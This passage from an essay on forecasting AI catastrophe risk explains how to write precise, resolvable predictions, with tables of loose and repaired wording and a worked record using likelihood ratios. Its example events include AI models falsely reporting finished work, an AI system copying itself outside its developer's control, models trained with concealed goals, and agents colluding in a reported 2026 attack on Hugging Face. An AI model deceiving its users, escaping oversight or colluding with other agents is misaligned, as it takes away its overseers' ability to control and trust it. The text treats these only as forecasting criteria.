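Most of these excuses depend on loose wording in the original commitment. The Roman physician Galen claimed that his treatment cured everyone except those it did not help, all of whom died, and concluded that it failed only in incurable cases. Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”* quotes the passage. Galen could not tell who was incurable until the patient died, so no death could count against the treatment. "Aligned", "autonomous" and "under control"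 can protect a prediction about AI in the same way if their meaning is decided only after the outcome is known.

Each sentence in the second column below has one main fault, and the sentence beside it fixes that fault. The estimates are for a person who starts at 20%.

| Fault | Sentence that escapes | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined term | "My estimate will rise if METR finds by the end of 2028 that an advanced AI is deceptive." | "It will rise if METR finds by the end of 2028 that a model on public sale falsely claimed to have finished its work in at least 50 of 1,000 ordinary tasks." |
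| No date | "My estimate will rise if the World Health Organization blames an epidemic on a germ designed with AI." | "It will rise if the World Health Organization does so by 31 December 2030." |
| No judge | "My estimate will fall if it's clear by the end of 2027 that AI companies keep their safety promises." | "It will fall if two of these three people, who disagree about AI risk, vote on 31 December 2027 that the companies have kept the promises on the attached list." |
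| No consequence if the event doesn't happen | "My estimate will be 27% if an AI system escapes by the end of 2028." | "It will be 27% if one escapes by then and 17% if none does." |
| Threshold raised once met | "My estimate will be 24% if AI agents do $100 million of damage by the end of 2028." (Later: "That was one careless company. I'll wait for $10 billion.") | "It will be 24% for damage between $100 million and $10 billion, 35% for more, and 18.3% for less." |
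| Test too unlikely to matter | "My estimate will be 60% if an AI system takes control of a nuclear weapon by the end of 2030." | "It will be 30% if a government reports by the end of 2030 that AI agents broke into a military network, and 18.2% if none does." |
| Deferral to peers | "My estimate will rise if the researchers I trust become more worried." | "I'll ask two of those researchers this month which event would worry them more, and put that event on my own list." |

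Defining a term usually means choosing a number that looks arbitrary. One of the most informative questions that McCaslin and colleagues wrote asks whether AI systems will shut people out of ordinary civic life by 2030. It counts any of several events, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or limiting internet access for more than 10% of its population for at least three months. A case that affected 4% of voters would be alarming but wouldn't count. They accepted this because "many voters" would have let everyone decide afterwards how many were enough.

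A prediction with no date can come true but can never fail. The person who makes it also avoids the small reductions they should make to their estimate after each year without the predicted event, so the estimate can only go up.

Some question writers propose a "resolution council", a group appointed beforehand to judge questions that no published source will settle. Three friends can do this for a private record, but its author shouldn't be one of the judges.

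The author can't later insist on a higher damage threshold, because the table already gives a number for it. With a 15% chance of damage in the middle range and a 5% chance in the higher one, the weighted average of the three estimates is 20%.

The nuclear weapon test is a red flag like Alice's, so unlikely that the estimate would hardly fall if it didn't happen. McCaslin and colleagues let an event's probability depend on an earlier event, so the author could add the nuclear test later, if agents broke into a military network and the test no longer seemed so unlikely.

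### A complete record

The person who began at 20%, with one entry about an escaped AI system, can now add an entry on interpretability and one on governance. As before, all the probabilities are invented. The record opens with the outcome and the date it was written:

"As of 1 January 2027, I estimate a 20% chance that the human population will fall below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause."

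| Event | Deadline | Chance | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio if it happens | Likelihood ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system escapes | 31 December 2028 | 30% | 27% | 17% | 1.48 | 0.82 |
| Researchers find planted flaws | 31 December 2027 | 25% | 14% | 22% | 0.65 | 1.13 |
| The US and China enforce limits | 31 December 2028 | 10% | 11% | 21% | 0.49 | 1.06 |

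Each row satisfies the averaging rule, and each likelihood ratio is the new odds divided by the old.

The chances in the third column are easy to get wrong. CXO Advisory reports that Tetlock's experts generally assigned probabilities as though their own view of the world were certainly correct. In the first worked example, an escape happened in 40.5% of the futures that ended in catastrophe but in only 30% of all futures, so somebody who pictured only the catastrophic futures would write about 40% instead of 30%.

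The resolution criteria make up the rest of the record.

**Escape.** An outside investigator confirms that an AI system kept a copy of itself running outside its developer's control for a week without being told to.

- A copy means the full set of numbers that make up the trained model, or an altered version of it. A program that contacts the original model over the internet doesn't count.
- "Outside its developer's control" means on computers that neither the developer nor a customer had provided for it. The copy may move between computers, but it must run for 168 hours without a break.
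- "Without being instructed to" means that nobody asked for a copy and the system's task didn't require one. A copy that a person downloaded or stole doesn't count.
- The investigator is a government agency, or an organization that the developer neither owns nor pays. It must have examined the computer logs and published its finding by the deadline.

In one test of interpretability, an outside group would secretly train flaws into 25 of 50 copies of a company's best model. Researchers who can inspect the copies' internal workings, but can't prompt them, would have to identify at least 20 of the 25 and wrongly flag no more than two of the others.

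- The best model is the one on public sale from that company with the highest score on Epoch AI's index when the group starts work.
- The flaws are of at least five kinds, including a concealed goal. The group gives the list to a third party before the search begins.
- Only the first completed trial counts, so that nobody can run ten and report the best.
- If nobody completes a trial by the deadline, the entry is void and the estimate doesn't move.

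**Governance.** Under an agreement between them, the US and China each have a rule in force that limits the computing power a company may use to train an AI model.

- Each rule gives a named authority the power to stop a training run. A signed or announced agreement doesn't count until the rules take effect.
- Inspectors from the other country or an international body have visited at least one data center in each country.
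- If either country repeals its rule before the deadline, the answer is no.

A friend who puts the risk at 2% judges all three entries, and has a copy of the text.

The author can test the wording on events that have already happened. Agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, but nobody has shown that they copied themselves, so the attack wouldn't count as an escape. The White House Accord of September 2026 wouldn't meet the governance criteria either, because no one can enforce it. An author who thinks either event should have counted needs to change the wording and its probability now.

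### Adding the entries together

Suppose that by the end of 2028 an AI system has escaped, the researchers have found only 13 of the 25 planted flaws, and the US and China have no agreement. Multiplying the starting odds by the three ratios gives:

0.25 × 1.48 × 1.13 × 1.06 = 0.44

Odds of 0.44 correspond to a probability of about 31%, which is probably too high. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the events are unrelated, apart from their connection with catastrophe. But the escape and the failed trial could both happen because developers can't see what their systems are planning, and the 27% estimate after an escape already allows for some of that.

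The record implies that the trial fails in 82.5% of the catastrophic futures and 73% of the others, which gives the ratio of 1.13. Among the futures that contain an escape, the trial might fail in 92% of the catastrophic ones and 90% of the others, because people who could read a model's plans would have caught many of the escapes. The ratio then shrinks to 1.02, and the final estimate is about 29%.

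Overlap can also work the other way. An escape might frighten governments into acting, so if one happened and they still reached no agreement, that should raise the estimate by more than a ratio of 1.06 would. Three entries have eight possible combinations, which is too many to think through carefully. The author could choose the two or three that matter most and write a direct estimate for each, such as "29% if there is an escape and neither of the others happens".

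If none of the three events happens, the ratios give an estimate of 19.7%. The missing good news almost cancels the missing bad news, so a person who feels much safer at the end of 2028 because nothing went wrong has overlooked the good news that didn't come either.

### When an event occurs

1. The judge compares the event with the written criteria and answers yes, no or void.
2. The author writes down the promised estimate and the date. If another entry has already resolved, the author multiplies the current odds by the ratio in the table, or uses the estimate written for that combination.
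3. Only then does the author decide whether to depart from that number. A departure needs its own line, with the new estimate and the reason.

The order matters because people who first ask "what do I think now?" tend to start from their old estimate and adjust it slightly, as Tetlock's experts did. If they start from the promised number, they have to justify not moving to it.

For example, suppose an investigator confirms in May 2027 that a copy of a model ran for nine days on a forgotten university server, did nothing there, and stopped when somebody unplugged the machine. The author writes "27%, as promised", but feels 23% is more accurate because the copy was harmless. But the criteria never required the copy to do anything. If most of the escapes the author imagined in January were equally idle, the estimate already allows for this and should stay at 27%. If the author had imagined systems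 that earned money and resisted removal, the copy's harmlessness is a good reason to prefer 23%, and the next version of the entry should describe those behaviors.

As with Christiano's bet, the estimate should also move before the deadline if the chance of an escape changes. If news in 2027 makes an escape 60% likely, the estimate should rise to 23%, while the two promised numbers stay the same.

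### Checking whether a record leans

A record can satisfy the averaging rule and still favor the answer its author wants. Suppose the interpretability entry were only "a company announces that it can read its models' plans", with the same 25% chance and the same 14% and 22%. Companies like to announce such things, so the true chance might be 60%. The estimate would then average 17.2%, nearly three points below the starting 20%, without any real evidence of safety. An author who wanted a higher estimate could accept any newspaper report of an escape but require a formal trial for good news.

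The simplest check is to compare the standard of proof for evidence that would raise the estimate with the standard for evidence that would lower it. If bad news needs an outside investigator with access to the logs, good news shouldn't rest on a company's own press release. The standard for voiding entries should also be the same in both directions, since the estimate will drift downward if its author voids every doubtful piece of bad news.

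The author could check the probabilities in the record by asking several acquaintances with different views how likely each event is, without showing them the estimates attached to it, and comparing their average with the recorded number. Averaging is especially useful for people with strong theories. In Tetlock's study, as Collins reports, the average forecast of the hedgehogs, who hold such theories, beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat about 70% of foxes.

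After several years, the results can also be used to check the author's probabilities for bias. If the author has written eight good-news tests, each with a 25% chance of coming true, about two should come true. Four or more would come true by luck about one time in nine, so that result shows little, but six or more would do so only about once in 240 times. The first record has three entries, too few to detect a bias.

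The choice of topics can also be biased. McCaslin and colleagues classified popular AI questions from forecasting websites and found that 48% concerned the acceleration of AI and 7% harm from it. In the questions drawn from their expert interviews, the shares were 36% and 20%. Someone who copies entries from popular questions will therefore learn much more about how fast AI is advancing than about whether it is dangerous. In the 2023 study, information about the speed of progress barely changed most participants' estimates.

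### Surprises that nobody listed

A person could object that people learn most from events they didn't think to list, so the effort of specifying events carefully goes into the wrong ones. The 2026 attack supports this objection. The METR and power-seeking questions of 2023 cover replication, resources and hacking, but not whether 1,200 agents that a company meant to keep apart would find a way to cooperate. Their cooperation was one of the facts that surprised Cotra.

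The risk analyst Nassim Taleb and his coauthors make the related criticism that forecasting tournaments can't measure the chance of rare extreme events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply that this was never the goal. Their program was meant to help intelligence analysts judge probabilities, which required questions that resolve quickly. They consider the two approaches complementary, since theirs is meant to identify real events with few false alarms, while Taleb's is meant to warn of risks to the whole system, even if many of the warnings prove false. This is a fair defense of tournaments, but AI catastrophe is the kind of event Taleb has in mind, and a forecaster can do well on dated questions for years and still be badly wrong about it.

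Listing more events is a poor solution. Tetlock once asked experts whether Canada would break up, then split the question into detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and the economy. Their probabilities added up to 1 for the simple question, but to an average of 1.58 for the scenarios. The foxes' total reached 2.09, and when they scaled their numbers back to 1, their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs. Someone who tries to imagine every route to an AI disaster may similarly find each one plausible and end up with too high an estimate.

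A short list still helps when something unlisted happens, because the author can compare the new event with those on the list. If investigators find agents cooperating in secret, the author can ask whether this is stronger or weaker evidence of catastrophe than an escape, which has a likelihood ratio of 1.48. If it is weaker, its ratio must be below 1.48, so an estimate of 20% shouldn't rise above 27%. Without that comparison, the author could easily raise the estimate to 40% after a week of dramatic news.

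The log of unlisted changes provides another check. Surprises are unpredictable, so over time they should move the estimate in both directions. Six unlisted events of similar size would all move it the same way by chance only about 3% of the time. If all six lower it, events may really have been more reassuring than the author expected, or the author may have noticed only the comforting surprises. If most of the movement in the log comes from unlisted events year after year, the list doesn't contain the author's real cruxes, and the author should replace some of the entries.

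A list doesn't help anyone interpret a new kind of event. Its author already knows the event happened when estimating how probable it was in each kind of future, and Fischhoff's students did badly at that even when they tried to ignore the outcome. The best remedy may be to describe the event, mixed in with four invented ones, to a friend who hasn't heard about it, and ask how likely each would be if AI were heading for catastrophe and if it weren't. This works for an obscure technical finding, but such a friend would be hard to find after an event as widely reported as the attack on Hugging Face.
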